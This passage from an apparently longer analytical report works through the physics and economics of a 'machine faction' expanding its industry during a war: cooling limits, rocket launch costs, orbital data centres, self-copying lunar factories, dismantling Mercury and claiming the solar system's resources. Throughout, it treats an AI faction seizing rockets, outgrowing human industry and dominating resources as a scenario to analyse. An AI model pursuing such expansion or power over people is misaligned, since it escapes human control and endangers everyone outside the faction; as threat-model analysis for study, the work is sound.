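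Chilling the chips does not get round the limit. The temperature that counts is the one at which heat finally leaves the system, as *A technological capability scale* shows, because the refrigerator uses up whatever the cold chip saves. *Slysh haloes* (2026) gives the least work needed to pump heat *Q* from a chip at temperature *T* to warmer surroundings as

*W* = *Q* × (*T*ₐ − *T*) ÷ *T*

where *T*ₐ is the temperature of the surroundings. For a superconducting chip at 4 K on an Earth at 300 K, each joule of heat from the chip costs at least 74 more to remove. Such a chip would have to be at least 75 times as efficient as an ordinary one to reduce the total heat. Cold computing makes more sense far from the Sun, where a radiator can itself be cold.

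Reversible computing could produce less heat per operation than the Landauer limit, because a reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards and so rarely has to erase anything. Nobody has built a large one, and it would have to run slowly to save energy. In the simplest designs, running ten times slower cuts the heat from each operation about tenfold, but a faction then needs ten times as many chips to do the same work in the same time. This is worthwhile when cooling is scarce and chips are plentiful. Early in a war, chips are more likely to be scarce and cooling plentiful, because chip plants are among the slowest things to build and the sea is still cold. A faction would then run its chips as fast and hot as it could without damaging them.

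## What does it cost to move machines into space?

A faction that ran short of cooling on Earth could put its next computers in orbit, where they would radiate most of their heat away from the planet. Sunlight there is stronger and almost constant, and collecting it takes no farmland. But until the faction had factories on the Moon or an asteroid, it would have to launch everything it used in space from Earth.

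### Climbing out of the gravity well

To carry a kilogram from Earth's surface to where the planet can no longer pull it back, a faction must supply

*GM* ÷ *R* ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ J, or 63 MJ

where *G*, *M* and *R* are again the gravitational constant and Earth's mass and radius. Reaching a low orbit 400 kilometres up takes just over half of that, about 33 MJ, which is the energy in three-quarters of a kilogram of petrol. Less than 4 MJ of it goes into gaining height. The rest gives the kilogram the sideways speed of 7.7 kilometres per second that keeps it from falling back. The Moon is so much lighter that escaping from its surface takes only 3 MJ.

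Rockets use far more energy than this because they have to carry their propellant, and much of what they burn early in a flight only lifts propellant that they will burn later. The rocket equation gives the total change in speed:

Δ*v* = *v*ₑ × ln(*m*₀ ÷ *m*₁)

Here Δ*v* is delta-v, *v*ₑ is the exhaust speed, *m*₀ is the mass at launch and *m*₁ is the mass left once the propellant is used up. Starship, the rocket SpaceX is testing, burns methane with oxygen, and its exhaust speed averages about 3.5 kilometres per second. At that speed, every extra 2.4 kilometres per second of delta-v doubles the launch mass. The delta-v figures for Earth in the table include about 1.5 kilometres per second lost to gravity and air resistance.

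| Journey | Ideal energy per kg | Delta-v | Launch mass per kg that arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's surface to low orbit | 33 MJ | 9.4 km/s | 15 kg |
| Earth's surface to escape | 63 MJ | 12.6 km/s | 37 kg |
| Moon's surface to escape | 3 MJ | 2.4 km/s | 2 kg |

The mass that arrives includes the rocket's own tanks and engines, so the cargo is smaller still. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study led by Avi Parrack, gives Starship 4,500 tonnes of propellant for 150 tonnes of cargo, or 30 kilograms for each kilogram delivered. A little over a fifth of the propellant is methane, which releases about 50 megajoules per kilogram, so the fuel energy per kilogram of cargo is

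30 × 0.22 × 50 MJ ≈ 330 MJ

That is ten times the ideal. Going further requires putting more mass into low orbit, about 2.5 kilograms for each kilogram that escapes Earth and five or six for each kilogram landed on the Moon.

The Moon's shallow gravity well would also allow launches without rockets. SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), the prospectus for its public share offering, describes a planned lunar mass driver, an electromagnetic track that would throw cargo into space. Cargo accelerated at 100 times Earth's gravity would reach the Moon's escape speed on a track about 3 kilometres long. Nobody has built one. On Earth, the air would slow and burn anything that left the track at that speed.

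### How soon a solar array repays its launch

A solar array in orbit soon generates as much energy as its launch used. Forethought estimates that arrays like those on SpaceX's newest Starlink internet satellites produce 91 watts per kilogram, and that a stripped-down design could produce 189. An orbit that follows the line between day and night keeps them in sunlight about 95 percent of the time. For the present array, the time to repay the rocket's fuel is

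3.3 × 10⁸ J ÷ (91 W × 0.95) ≈ 3.8 × 10⁶ s, or 44 days

Much lighter arrays may be possible. Binder's plastic film weighs 100 grams per square metre. With an equal weight of frame and wiring, and the same efficiency and losses as on the ground, it would deliver about 1,360 watts per kilogram in space. Nobody has flown anything like it, and the film would need a coating because oxygen atoms in low orbit erode plastic.

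The last column of the table is for a faction that makes its methane from air, water and electricity, a process assumed to waste half the energy.

| Array | Watts per kg | Ideal launch energy (33 MJ) | Rocket fuel (330 MJ) | Fuel made with electricity (650 MJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present Starlink type | 91 | 4 days | 44 days | 87 days |
| Stripped-down silicon | 189 | 2 days | 21 days | 42 days |
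| Very light film | 1,360 | 7 hours | 3 days | 6 days |

Even 87 days is much less than the year or so that today's panels take to generate the energy used to make them. The film in orbit would generate the energy used to make and launch it in a little over three days, compared with 10.4 days for Binder's full system on the ground.

But the power would be in orbit, and the factories that make film and rockets would be on the ground. Unless a faction beamed the energy down, it could power only machines in space. Computers suit this arrangement best, since they take in electricity and send back only data. Smelters and machine shops would also need a steady supply of ore and metal.

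Building a rocket also takes energy, and more than its fuel does if the rocket flies only once. The world uses about 6 megajoules of energy per dollar of output, and Forethought puts the cost of building a Starship at $90 million. If building rockets takes an average amount of energy per dollar, a Starship that carried 200 tonnes once and was then lost would add 2,700 MJ per kilogram of cargo. A present-day array would take about 13 months to generate enough energy to cover both the rocket and the fuel. With ten flights per rocket, this falls to three months.

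### Prices and rockets in late 2026

Propellant is a very small part of the price of a launch. Forethought estimates that a full load for Starship costs about $900,000, or $6 per kilogram of cargo, while the price of reaching orbit in 2026 is about $1,500 per kilogram. Parameter reports that the bank BNP Paribas puts the price per kilogram at $1,500 to $3,600. Most of the money pays for rockets or rocket parts that fly only once, and for the people and sites that prepare them.

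Launch costs fell from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram to about $2,700 in 2010 with the first Falcon 9, SpaceX's main working rocket, according to NASA figures in SpaceX's prospectus. One Falcon 9 booster has since been reused 34 times, but the upper stage is still lost on every launch. Both stages of Starship are meant to be reusable.

Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on its 14th flight (CBS News, *SpaceX launches Starship on giant rocket's first flight to orbit*, 2026). It did so again on 13 November with 26 Starlink satellites aboard (Dinner, *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test*, 2026). SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster in the launch tower's mechanical arms but called off the attempt. The booster came down in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded (AsiaOne, *SpaceX's Starship soars into orbit after double catch thwarted*, 2026). SpaceX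 has caught and reflown boosters of an earlier version. The upper stage is harder to reuse because it re-enters much faster, and its heat shield must withstand more than 1,400 °C without needing long repairs.

Forethought calculates what a launch would cost at different levels of reuse, assuming that a reusable Starship carries 150 tonnes. SpaceX designed the current version to carry only 100 tonnes, so the last column repeats the calculation with that figure.

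| Flights per rocket | Cost per flight | Per kg at 150 t | Per kg at 100 t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $14 million | $93 | $140 |
| 25 | $7.6 million | $51 | $76 |
| 50 | $4.8 million | $32 | $48 |
| 100 | $2.9 million | $19 | $29 |

These figures are SpaceX's costs rather than its prices. The company has little reason to pass on the savings while it has no close competitor, but a faction that owned the rockets would pay only the cost. Forethought expects the nearest rivals to be three to five years behind, so there might be only one fleet worth controlling at the start of a war.

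### Tonnes in orbit and tonnes on the ground

The world launches about 3,000 tonnes a year, according to Eka's *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1* (2026). SpaceX accounts for more than four-fifths of that. By March 2026, it had put a total of about 7,400 tonnes into orbit, roughly the weight of the iron in the Eiffel Tower.

Rockets lift about 3,000 tonnes a year. Halloy and colleagues estimate that industry on the ground moves that much in three seconds. The world's steelworks make around 1.9 billion tonnes of steel a year, over 600,000 times the mass that rockets lift. A faction that seized every working rocket on Earth could therefore move almost none of its industry off the planet in the first months of a war.

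That could change quickly if Starship became reusable. A single Starship carrying 100 tonnes every six days would lift about 6,000 tonnes a year, twice what the world launches now. To launch a million tonnes a year, a faction would need about 27 flights a day. If each rocket lasted 25 flights, the faction would have to build 400 a year, slightly more than the 365 a year that SpaceX has discussed as an eventual goal.

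The fuel to launch a million tonnes a year would hold about 5 × 10¹⁷ joules, an average of 16 GW, which is less than a thousandth of human energy use. The methane would be about 0.3 percent of world natural gas production. The faction would also have to make nearly 100,000 tonnes of liquid oxygen a day and build new launch pads, tanks and rocket factories. All of this is small compared with the steel industry, but it would take time to build, and an enemy could easily find the launch sites.

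Even at a million tonnes a year, launching solar arrays would be a slow way to replace Earth as a source of power. Matching the 19 TW that humanity uses would take about 220 million tonnes of present-day arrays, or 220 years of launches. With very light film, it would take 15 million tonnes and 15 years. These figures exclude the equipment that the arrays would power.

### Orbital data centres

Several companies are already preparing to put computers in orbit, so there will soon be better evidence on what it costs to move machines off Earth. SpaceX has the largest plan, a constellation called Starmind. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licensed up to a million Starmind satellites. Each would be 70 to 75 metres across (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). SpaceX must launch the first by November 2033 and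 finish the constellation by November 2040 (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*).

The company aims to launch 100 GW of computing a year, which it expects to weigh about a million tonnes. *Starmind* (Canales, 2026) compares the thousands of launches a year this would take with the roughly 145 that US authorities have approved or cleared for Starship. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most. He used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the licence, but the launch figures do not depend on his opinion. A faction at war could ignore the legal cap but would still have to build the rockets.

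SpaceX's goal also depends on very light satellites. It allows a million tonnes for 100 GW, or 10 kilograms per kilowatt, including solar arrays, computers and radiators. In Forethought's slower scenario, 1,095 launches of 150 tonnes deploy about 4 GW, or 41 kilograms per kilowatt. At that ratio, 100 GW a year would take more than 27,000 such launches, and all the rockets flying today could put about 70 MW of computing into orbit in a year, 7 percent of what one nuclear reactor could power on the ground.

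The attraction of orbit is its sunlight. Forethought estimates that a panel there collects three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground, and SpaceX claims more than five times. The advantage over Binder's film lying flat at a sunny site is about 6.5 times. An orbital data centre also needs few batteries, which make up 69 percent of the cost in Forethought's example of an all-solar power supply on the ground.

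Forethought compares the cost of running a gigawatt of computing for five years.

| Location and power supply | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Earth, electricity grid | $37.6 billion |
| Earth, own solar panels and gas turbines | $36.8 billion |
| Earth, own solar panels and batteries | $42.5 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion |
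| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion |

On these figures, orbit becomes competitive at a launch price of around $100 per kilogram, a fifteenth of today's price. Cheap launches alone would not be enough, because the two cheapest orbital cases also assume hardware 17 and 54 percent lighter than on the ground. The computing equipment itself costs $25.6 billion in every case. A faction short of chips would gain little by moving to orbit, because it would still have the same number of chips.

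At today's launch prices, building in orbit costs much more than building on the ground. BNP Paribas estimates that a gigawatt of capacity costs more than $100 billion in space and $35 to $50 billion on the ground, and thinks launch prices would have to fall below $300 per kilogram for orbit to compete. An analyst quoted in Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026) puts the cost before chips at $75 per watt in orbit and $17 on the ground, with most of the difference due to launch. Forethought's figure of 41 kilograms per kilowatt leads to a similar result, since launching a gigawatt at $1,500 per kilogram would cost about $62 billion. In the four independent cost models that Canales reviewed, orbit is about 1.5 to more than 3 times as expensive as the ground.

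Much of the companies' interest comes from problems that a machine faction might not have. New data centres in many parts of the US wait up to five years for a grid connection, and local opposition has blocked or delayed others. A faction that controlled its territory could build power stations and data centres wherever it liked. It would have more reason to go to orbit once it ran short of land or neared Earth's heat limits.

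### A radiator for one megawatt

To radiate a satellite's heat, Forethought considers a flat panel with white paint on both sides, which absorbs little sunlight but emits infrared well. The heat that each square metre sheds is

*P* = 2εσ*T*⁴ − α*S* − *V*(α*AS* + εσ*T*ₑ⁴)

The first term is the infrared that both sides of the panel emit at temperature *T*, where ε = 0.92 measures how well the paint emits. The second is direct sunlight, of which the paint absorbs a share α = 0.09. The last is sunlight reflected by Earth plus Earth's own infrared, which it radiates at *T*ₑ = 253 K. *A* is again the share of sunlight that Earth reflects, and *V* = 0.25 allows for how much of the panel's view Earth fills.

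Forethought's version of the formula also uses α for Earth's infrared. That is a mistake, because a surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well. Correcting the mistake lowers the result by 48 watts per square metre, or about 8 percent at 20 °C. A faction could more than recover the loss by turning the panel edge-on to the Sun.

At 20 °C the corrected formula gives 585 watts per square metre, so shedding a megawatt takes

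10⁶ W ÷ 585 W/m² ≈ 1,700 m²

This is a square panel about 41 metres on a side. The masses below are based on Forethought's two carbon-fibre designs, which weigh 3.6 and 2.4 kilograms per square metre, including pumps and pipes.

| Panel temperature | Heat shed per m² | Area for 1 MW | Mass for 1 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C, heavier design | 585 W | 1,700 m² | 6.2 tonnes |
| 40 °C, lighter design | 820 W | 1,200 m² | 2.9 tonnes |
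| 80 °C, lighter design | 1,440 W | 700 m² | 1.7 tonnes |

The solar array for the same megawatt would be far bigger, covering 7,000 to 8,000 square metres and weighing 8 to 18 tonnes, including the extra area that Forethought allows for ageing. Radiators would outweigh the array only if it were as light as Binder's film, which could supply a megawatt with less than a tonne. Today's processors slow down at about 85 °C, so their coolant has to stay at 60 °C or below. A faction that used chips built for higher temperatures could make its radiators smaller.

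None of these designs has flown yet. The International Space Station's radiators, which date from the 1990s, shed about 13 watts per kilogram, so shedding a megawatt would take 77 tonnes of them. They shed less per kilogram than the new designs partly because they run much colder than computers would need. NASA's ground tests of carbon panels suggest about 90 watts per kilogram, roughly half of what Forethought's heavier design assumes. The consultancy BCG still lists cooling and in-orbit maintenance as the main bottlenecks for space data centres.

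Forethought appears to be right that cooling is unlikely to prevent orbital data centres, at least once launch is cheap. At $100 per kilogram, launching even 77 tonnes of radiators per megawatt would cost $7.7 billion per gigawatt. That cost would make orbital data centres commercially uncompetitive, but it would not stop a faction that had run out of cooling capacity on Earth.

### Repairs, radiation and links

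A chip that fails in orbit is not replaced by a technician, as it would be on Earth, and the share of the array and radiator that served it goes unused. Forethought assumes that 9 percent of chips fail each year, based on a large cluster run by Meta. After five years 38 percent of the chips would have failed, and Forethought adds 38 percent to the cost of everything except the chips. The rate in orbit could be higher or lower.

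This loss matters to commercial operators because they expect to use their hardware for about five years. It matters less to a faction that grows quickly. In six months the faction would lose under 5 percent of its chips, far fewer than it would add if its industry doubled every month. Robots might eventually do the repairs, though they would need spare parts from the ground.

For Project Suncatcher, announced in November 2025, Google tested its Trillium AI chip's resistance to radiation in a proton beam. Memory irregularities began at 2.7 times the dose the chip would receive in five years behind shielding at 550 kilometres, but Google found no permanent failures at 20 times that dose. Radiation is stronger in higher orbits, and Forethought expects chips to degrade within a year or two at 800 to 1,000 kilometres, where part of Starmind would fly.

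Training a large AI model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, and present laser links between satellites are far too slow for that. Google's Suncatcher project would fly satellites in clusters, a kilometre or less apart, with links of 1 to 2 terabits per second. Until someone shows that this works, orbit is better suited to running many separate copies of a finished model, which could plan or control weapons without much contact with one another. A faction would probably keep training new models on the ground.

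### Who expects what

SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, has said that space will be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. In August he said the company expected to launch its first orbital AI satellite in 2027 (Fortune, 2026), although SpaceX's June prospectus gives 2028 as the earliest date. SpaceX also warned investors that orbital computing relies on unproven technologies and may never be commercially viable, according to Reuters. Starcloud, a start-up that wants to build large stations in orbit, projects infrastructure costs of $5 billion per gigawatt if launch costs fall to about $500 per kilogram by 2028 or 2029, according to Futurum Group. Forethought found Starcloud's published estimates too optimistic.

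Google's threshold for orbital data centres is a launch price of about $200 per kilogram. Harper (2026) argues in *The $200/kg Threshold* that reaching this price only means that launch cost no longer decides whether they are viable, and that power, cooling, radiation and communications start to matter. The consultancy Bain thinks orbital data centres could begin to grow in the early 2030s.

Forethought expects orbital data centers to supply little of the world's computing before 2030, and perhaps much or most of the computing that companies add during the 2030s. Its slow scenario assumes three Starship launches a day in 2031, and its fast one assumes up to 100 GW in orbit by the end of 2030. A reader of Forethought's newsletter called this forecast far too optimistic and gave less than a 5 percent chance of either launch prices of $100 per kilogram or daily Starship flights by 2032. The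 reader gave no calculation, but even the slow scenario requires over 1,000 flights in 2031, and Starship had reached orbit twice by the end of November 2026.

Forethought's forecast assumes that AI does not transform the economy, so it describes where a machine faction would start, not how fast it could expand launch capacity. Going from 3,000 tonnes a year to a million takes 8.4 doublings. Falcon launches rose from about 25 in 2020 to 165 in 2025, doubling every 22 months, and at that pace the increase would take about 15 years. If automated factories doubled launch capacity every month, it would take about eight months. Because launch is such a small industry, a faction could also expand it faster than the rest of the economy. At $100 per kilogram, launching a million tonnes would cost $100 billion, a thousandth of what the world economy now produces in a year.

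Moving machines into space on this scale would do some damage to Earth. The Secure World Foundation and the American Astronomical Society have raised concerns about collisions, re-entering satellites and the night sky, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Forethought estimates that 100 GW of orbital computing would deposit 30 to 70 times as much aluminium oxide in the upper atmosphere as the large satellite fleets now planned, which could affect the ozone layer. A faction could avoid most of this pollution by moving dead satellites to higher orbits, but this would use propellant on hardware that no longer helped it fight.

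## When would industry in space outgrow industry on Earth?

A faction could avoid launching most of its space industry from Earth by sending a seed factory and letting it multiply. The seed would start millions of times smaller than industry on Earth, but it would have far more room to grow.

### How a seed factory works

On the Moon, excavators would carry soil to a refinery, which would use heat and electric current to extract oxygen, silicon, iron and aluminium. Other machines would turn the silicon into solar cells. Printers and moulds would shape the metal into parts, and robots would assemble them into more excavators, refineries, printers and robots.

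A factory's "closure" is the share of itself that it can make. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, cites estimates of 90 to 96 percent for manufacturing in space. The rest would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", which are light but hard to make, such as chips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

The study explains why the last few percent are so hard. For each element, the soil that a factory must process to make a kilogram of machinery is

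*R* = *O* ÷ (*E* × *I*)

where *O* is the element's share of the machinery, *I* its share of the soil and *E* the fraction that the refinery recovers, which the study takes as 93 percent. Lunar soil contains about 14 parts per million of copper, so a machine that is 1 percent copper needs the copper from 750 kilograms of soil. A factory using the same 84 elements as American industry would have to process nearly three tonnes of soil per kilogram of machinery to supply itself completely. With a simpler design of 18 elements, it would need 45 kilograms. In both cases, 14 kilograms or less is enough for 90 percent closure.

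A surplus of easily made products doesn't make up for a missing part. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) notes that extra steel cannot replace electronics, measuring instruments, or actuators, which make machines move. Some shortages could be solved in space. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) predicts that a lunar factory could make all of its own parts if it also had material from asteroids.

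Chips are the hardest components to make in space. *Is In Situ Electronics Fabrication Feasible on the Moon?* (2022) concludes that making transistors there is not feasible and proposes vacuum tubes instead. Tubes might control a smelter, but they are far too large and use far too much power to run a modern AI system. A seed factory would therefore import its chips from Earth at first, which is practical only while the factory is small.

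### Published designs

Freitas and Gilbreath describe a 100-tonne seed that could make its own mass in machinery every year. An earlier NASA working group estimated that a 100-tonne plant that never copied itself would need 6,000 years to make a million tonnes of solar cells, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. If the number of plants instead doubled every year for ten years, the resulting 1,024 plants could do the job in about six more.

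*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) describes a factory that needs less starting mass because it improves as it grows. The first set of machines weighs 7.7 tonnes, draws 64 kilowatts and includes eight printers and three robots that people steer from Earth. It can make only crude alloys, so its first products are two and a half times as heavy as the machines they copy. Later generations make better materials and more of their own electronics, with 90 percent made in the third generation, 99 percent in the fifth and all of it in the sixth. The fourth generation builds the machines that print chips.

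The process takes about 20 years. At full speed, 41 tonnes landed on the Moon grow into up to 40,000 tonnes of industry with up to 100,000 robots. At half speed, 12 tonnes grow into 156 tonnes with 60 robots. The main source of carbon and nitrogen is the Moon's polar ice, which is limited, so the fifth generation also sets aside material for six spacecraft to carry a 72-tonne seed to the asteroid belt.

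These results depend heavily on how fast the machines work. Metzger and colleagues assume that each printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour, although commercial printers managed 0.10 to 0.15. They also assume sunlight 70 percent of the time, which is possible only on a few peaks near the poles. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* calculates that on these assumptions the first set of machines would make 24.5 tonnes a year, and also tests a case where a fifth of the parts are faulty. With that many faults, output would fall to 2.2 tonnes if the printers made 0.1 kilograms an hour and had sunlight 40 percent of the time. The first crude copy would then take nearly nine years to make instead of nine months. Metzger and colleagues expect casting to be much faster than printing, which would recover most of the loss.

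*Self-Replicating Machines are the only means through which to spread* (Ellery, 2021) describes a 10-tonne factory that becomes more than 1.5 million factories in 13 generations, which implies that each factory makes two copies per generation. Ellery puts the launch cost at $7.5 billion, or $750,000 per kilogram. If Starship reaches $100 per kilogram to low orbit, as it might, landing the same factory on the Moon would cost closer to $6 million, and launch cost would hardly limit a faction's choice of seed factory.

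### Taking Mercury apart

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) has the most ambitious plan, which is to build a Dyson swarm from Mercury. It starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. A tenth of the power launches material into space, and the rest goes to refining or is lost. Half of the material becomes solar collectors, which beam a third of the sunlight they catch back to Mercury as useful power. Turning rock into a working collector takes five years. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

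On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, each square kilometre of collectors powers the launch of enough material each year to build about 135 more. With *a* = 135 and the five-year wait as *L*, Binder's formula for construction delays gives a doubling time of about eight and a half months, much shorter than the wait itself. But Armstrong and Sandberg don't count the work of building mines, refineries and launchers, which would have to multiply as quickly as the collectors, so a real project would probably be slower.

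thequantummilkman's *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* suggests that heat is a bigger problem. Lifting all of Mercury against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, and under the plan, refining and losses take nine times as much. If all the energy for refining and losses became heat on the planet, spread evenly over the 31 years, the surface would have to be at about 7,900 K to radiate it away, compared with about 5,800 K for the Sun's surface. Keeping Mercury at 1,000 K would stretch the work to roughly 120,000 years.

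However, a faction that only wanted to outgrow Earth would need very little of Mercury. About two million square kilometres of collectors would supply 6 PW, the most that solar panels could produce on all of Earth's land. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, the swarm would pass that size in about its 17th year, after using one part in 20 billion of the planet. At 1,000 K, Mercury could radiate the heat from removing that much material in five minutes. The heat limit therefore prevents a faction from dismantling all of Mercury quickly, but not from building a swarm more powerful than all industry on Earth.

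### A crossover model

The date at which space overtakes Earth can be estimated with a simple model, calculated here from figures in the designs above. Industry on Earth starts at 19 TW and doubles at a steady rate until it reaches the land ceiling of 6 PW. A seed of *m* tonnes starts on the Moon at the same time and doubles without a ceiling. Metzger and colleagues' first set uses about 8,400 watts per tonne, so the number of doublings the seed needs is

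*n* = log₂(6 × 10¹⁵ W ÷ (8,400 W × *m*))

A 100-tonne seed needs 32.7. The table multiplies this number by different doubling times, assuming that the seed makes all its own parts.

| Seed mass | Doublings needed | Doubling every year | Doubling every month | Doubling every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tonnes | 36 | 36 years | 3.0 years | 72 weeks |
| 100 tonnes | 33 | 33 years | 2.7 years | 65 weeks |
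| 1,000 tonnes | 29 | 29 years | 2.5 years | 59 weeks |
| 100,000 tonnes | 23 | 23 years | 1.9 years | 46 weeks |

Making the seed 10,000 times heavier shortens the wait for the crossover by only about a third, while halving the doubling time cuts the wait in half. If floating panels raised Earth's ceiling to 20 PW, industry in space would need less than two extra doublings to overtake industry on Earth. Sending the seed a year later delays the crossover by a year.

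A forecast by Metzger and colleagues gives a similar date. They expect industry in space to triple its energy use every year once it no longer needs supplies from Earth. At that rate, its energy use would pass 6 PW about 17 years after the fifth generation, or under 40 years after the first landing.

Monthly doubling is much harder to justify on the Moon than on Earth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) concludes that robot numbers might double within months in an economy that already makes motors and chips. A seed factory on the Moon has to start with soil, and away from the poles it has two weeks of darkness every month.

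The Moon is much smaller than Earth, so even covering all of it with Binder's film would supply only about 2.6 PW. To pass 6 PW, a faction would have to put collectors in free space, probably by launching parts from the Moon with a mass driver. *Design Limits on Large Space Stations* (2024) describes Justin Lewis-Weber's lunar factory, which would build such a launcher and use it to send solar power equipment to Earth orbit.

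### Dependence on parts from Earth

Relying on imports from Earth can delay the crossover far more than starting small or doubling slowly. If a share *v* of each new machine's mass comes from Earth and rockets land *L* tonnes of imports a year, industry in space can add at most *L* ÷ *v* tonnes of machines a year, and it stops growing exponentially once it reaches that rate.

Industry in space would weigh about 700 billion tonnes by the time it used 6 PW. Electronics make up about 5 percent of Metzger and colleagues' first set. If that share held, importing all the electronics from Earth would mean shipping about 36 billion tonnes. Rockets that lifted a million tonnes a year to low orbit, over 300 times what they lift now, could land about 180,000 tonnes a year on the Moon. The table shows when a 100-tonne seed that could double every year would overtake industry on Earth at that launch rate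 and at 300 times that rate.

| Share of each machine imported | 180,000 tonnes landed a year | 54 million tonnes landed a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (all electronics) | 200,000 years | 690 years |
| 0.5% (a tenth of electronics) | 20,000 years | 92 years |
| 0.05% (a hundredth of electronics) | 2,000 years | 36 years |
| None | 33 years | 33 years |

Metzger and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their own model, in which launches grow exponentially if the Moon never makes chips. But a faction would not need chip plants there immediately. If it imported all its electronics, it could keep its industry doubling every year for almost 16 years by landing 180,000 tonnes a year. If industry doubled every month, imports would limit growth after about a year.

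Until a faction can make chips in space, its industry there will depend on chip plants and launch sites on Earth. The faction would therefore have to defend part of the planet, and an enemy could stop its growth in space by attacking only targets on Earth.

### Using nearby resources first

People dig iron ore in Australia even though the asteroids contain far more metal, because the ore is close to the machines that use it. On this argument, a very capable AI would find space easier to reach than people do, but it would also find Earth easier to mine, so it would use up the planet's accessible resources before relying on distant ones.

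Larger resources in space are no reason to expect a faction to leave Earth alone. The usual argument, which Soares made about the Sun and the biosphere, is that an AI can take both. If Anyone Builds It's *Can the AI be satisfied* compares this with the way people treat chimpanzees. Humans already have plenty of land, yet they still clear chimpanzee habitat.

The crossover model supports both arguments. If industry on Earth and in space doubles at the same rate, solar panels cover Earth's land after about eight doublings, when a 100-tonne seed in space still needs 24 more to match Earth's industry. To overtake Earth before the land was full, the seed would have to double about four times as fast. A seed that small would also barely slow growth on Earth.

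Industry on Earth can also supply a much bigger seed. Suppose a faction that doubles its industry every year covers the land with industry first, then delivers 54 million tonnes to the Moon in a single year. Supplying the fuel would take about 6 TW, a thousandth of the faction's power. Its industry in space would overtake industry on Earth in year 23, ten years sooner than if it had sent a 100-tonne seed at the start. By the time of the big shipment, that early seed would have grown to only about 51,000 tonnes.

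But a faction could make that shipment before covering all the land. After four doublings, panels would cover 5 percent of the land and supply 300 TW, still 50 times what the fuel requires. If the faction shipped the same 54 million tonnes then, its industry in space would pass 6 PW in about year 19. This schedule is very optimistic, because launch capacity would have to grow about 100,000-fold in five years, doubling every three to four months. A faction that stopped covering land at that point would also have less power than a rival that continued, and would need almost 15 years to catch up. It could accept that gap in peacetime, but in a war the rival might destroy it before it caught up.

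### Claiming the solar system

In Forethought's essay on economic dominance, Davidson examines how much a leader could gain by claiming unowned resources in space. His example is a country that produces 90 percent of world output because it has better technology. Normally this lead would be temporary, because the country would eventually run out of technology to discover and others would catch up by copying what it had. But if it claimed 90 percent of the solar system while it was ahead, it would keep most of the resources even after everyone had the same technology.

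This makes an existing lead permanent without enlarging it. A country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of space, especially if others could see that letting it take everything would leave them at its mercy. Davidson thinks a leader could plausibly take more than its proportional share. It might, for example, persuade others not to resist by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty.

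The size of the effect depends on how steeply claims in space rise with an early lead in output. If each side's claims grew with the square of its output, a country with 60 percent of output would get 69 percent of space. To get 90 percent, its claims would have to grow with more than the fifth power of output. The main uncertainty in the argument is whether anything in space would make claims grow that steeply.

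Metzger and colleagues warn that the first nation to control self-expanding industry in space would have a "perpetual lead" over any nation that started later. If both nations doubled their industry every year, a one-year head start would give the first nation two-thirds of the solar system's resources by the time their industries filled it. If both doubled every month, the same head start would give it 99.98 percent.

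### Would the first mover keep its lead?

Some people who work on space governance think the first faction to start a Dyson swarm could win control of the Sun's energy. In one reworking of Armstrong and Sandberg's model, the first mover's collectors grow about 80-fold in four years, so a rival would have to spend $40 billion to match what began as a $500 million project. The first mover might also already hold the best asteroid mines, or pass off its early collectors as power supplies for mining.

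Critics doubt that a long head start is likely. Any faction that could build self-copying industry in space could also build it on Earth, and would know that waiting a year might be fatal. Rivals with similar technology would therefore start at about the same time. This is a strong objection to scenarios in which rivals fail to notice what the first faction is doing, but it is weaker in a war, where one faction might keep destroying another's launch sites.

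The necessary research would also be hard to keep secret. Most of the machinery for self-copying industry in space doesn't exist, and developing it quickly would take a programme larger than Apollo. Even once it existed, radiation damage and the difficulty of sending power and data between planets might keep any one faction from controlling everything.

The first mover could build collectors close to the Sun to shade any built further out, but a latecomer could do the same to the first mover by building closer still. This contest would continue until collectors any closer would overheat, so it would favour the faction with the most heat-resistant design, which need not be the first to arrive.

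The most serious objection is that growth on Earth could decide the outcome before space becomes important. A 100-tonne seed needs more than 24 doublings to match the 19 TW that humanity uses today. By then, if industry on Earth doubled at the same rate, it would have been at its ceiling for 16 doublings and would have about 300 times as much power as the industry in space. A first mover would therefore have to protect its seed from far stronger enemies for most of its growth.

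## Is a faction safer on Earth or in space?

A seed factory in space that needs years to catch up with industry on Earth must survive until then, and so must whatever its owner left behind. Strategists have long argued about whether Earth or space is the better place to fight from, but they were considering wars between human states, and mostly Earth orbit rather than the Moon or anything farther out.

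### The case for the high ground

Everett Dolman, who taught strategy to US Air Force officers, made the best-known case for space in *Astropolitik* (2002). He argued that whoever controls low orbit controls access to everything beyond it and can dominate the Earth below. From orbit, a state can see the whole surface and strike anywhere on it. It can also decide who may leave Earth by shooting down other states' rockets as they climb. Dolman wanted the US to take control of low orbit first.

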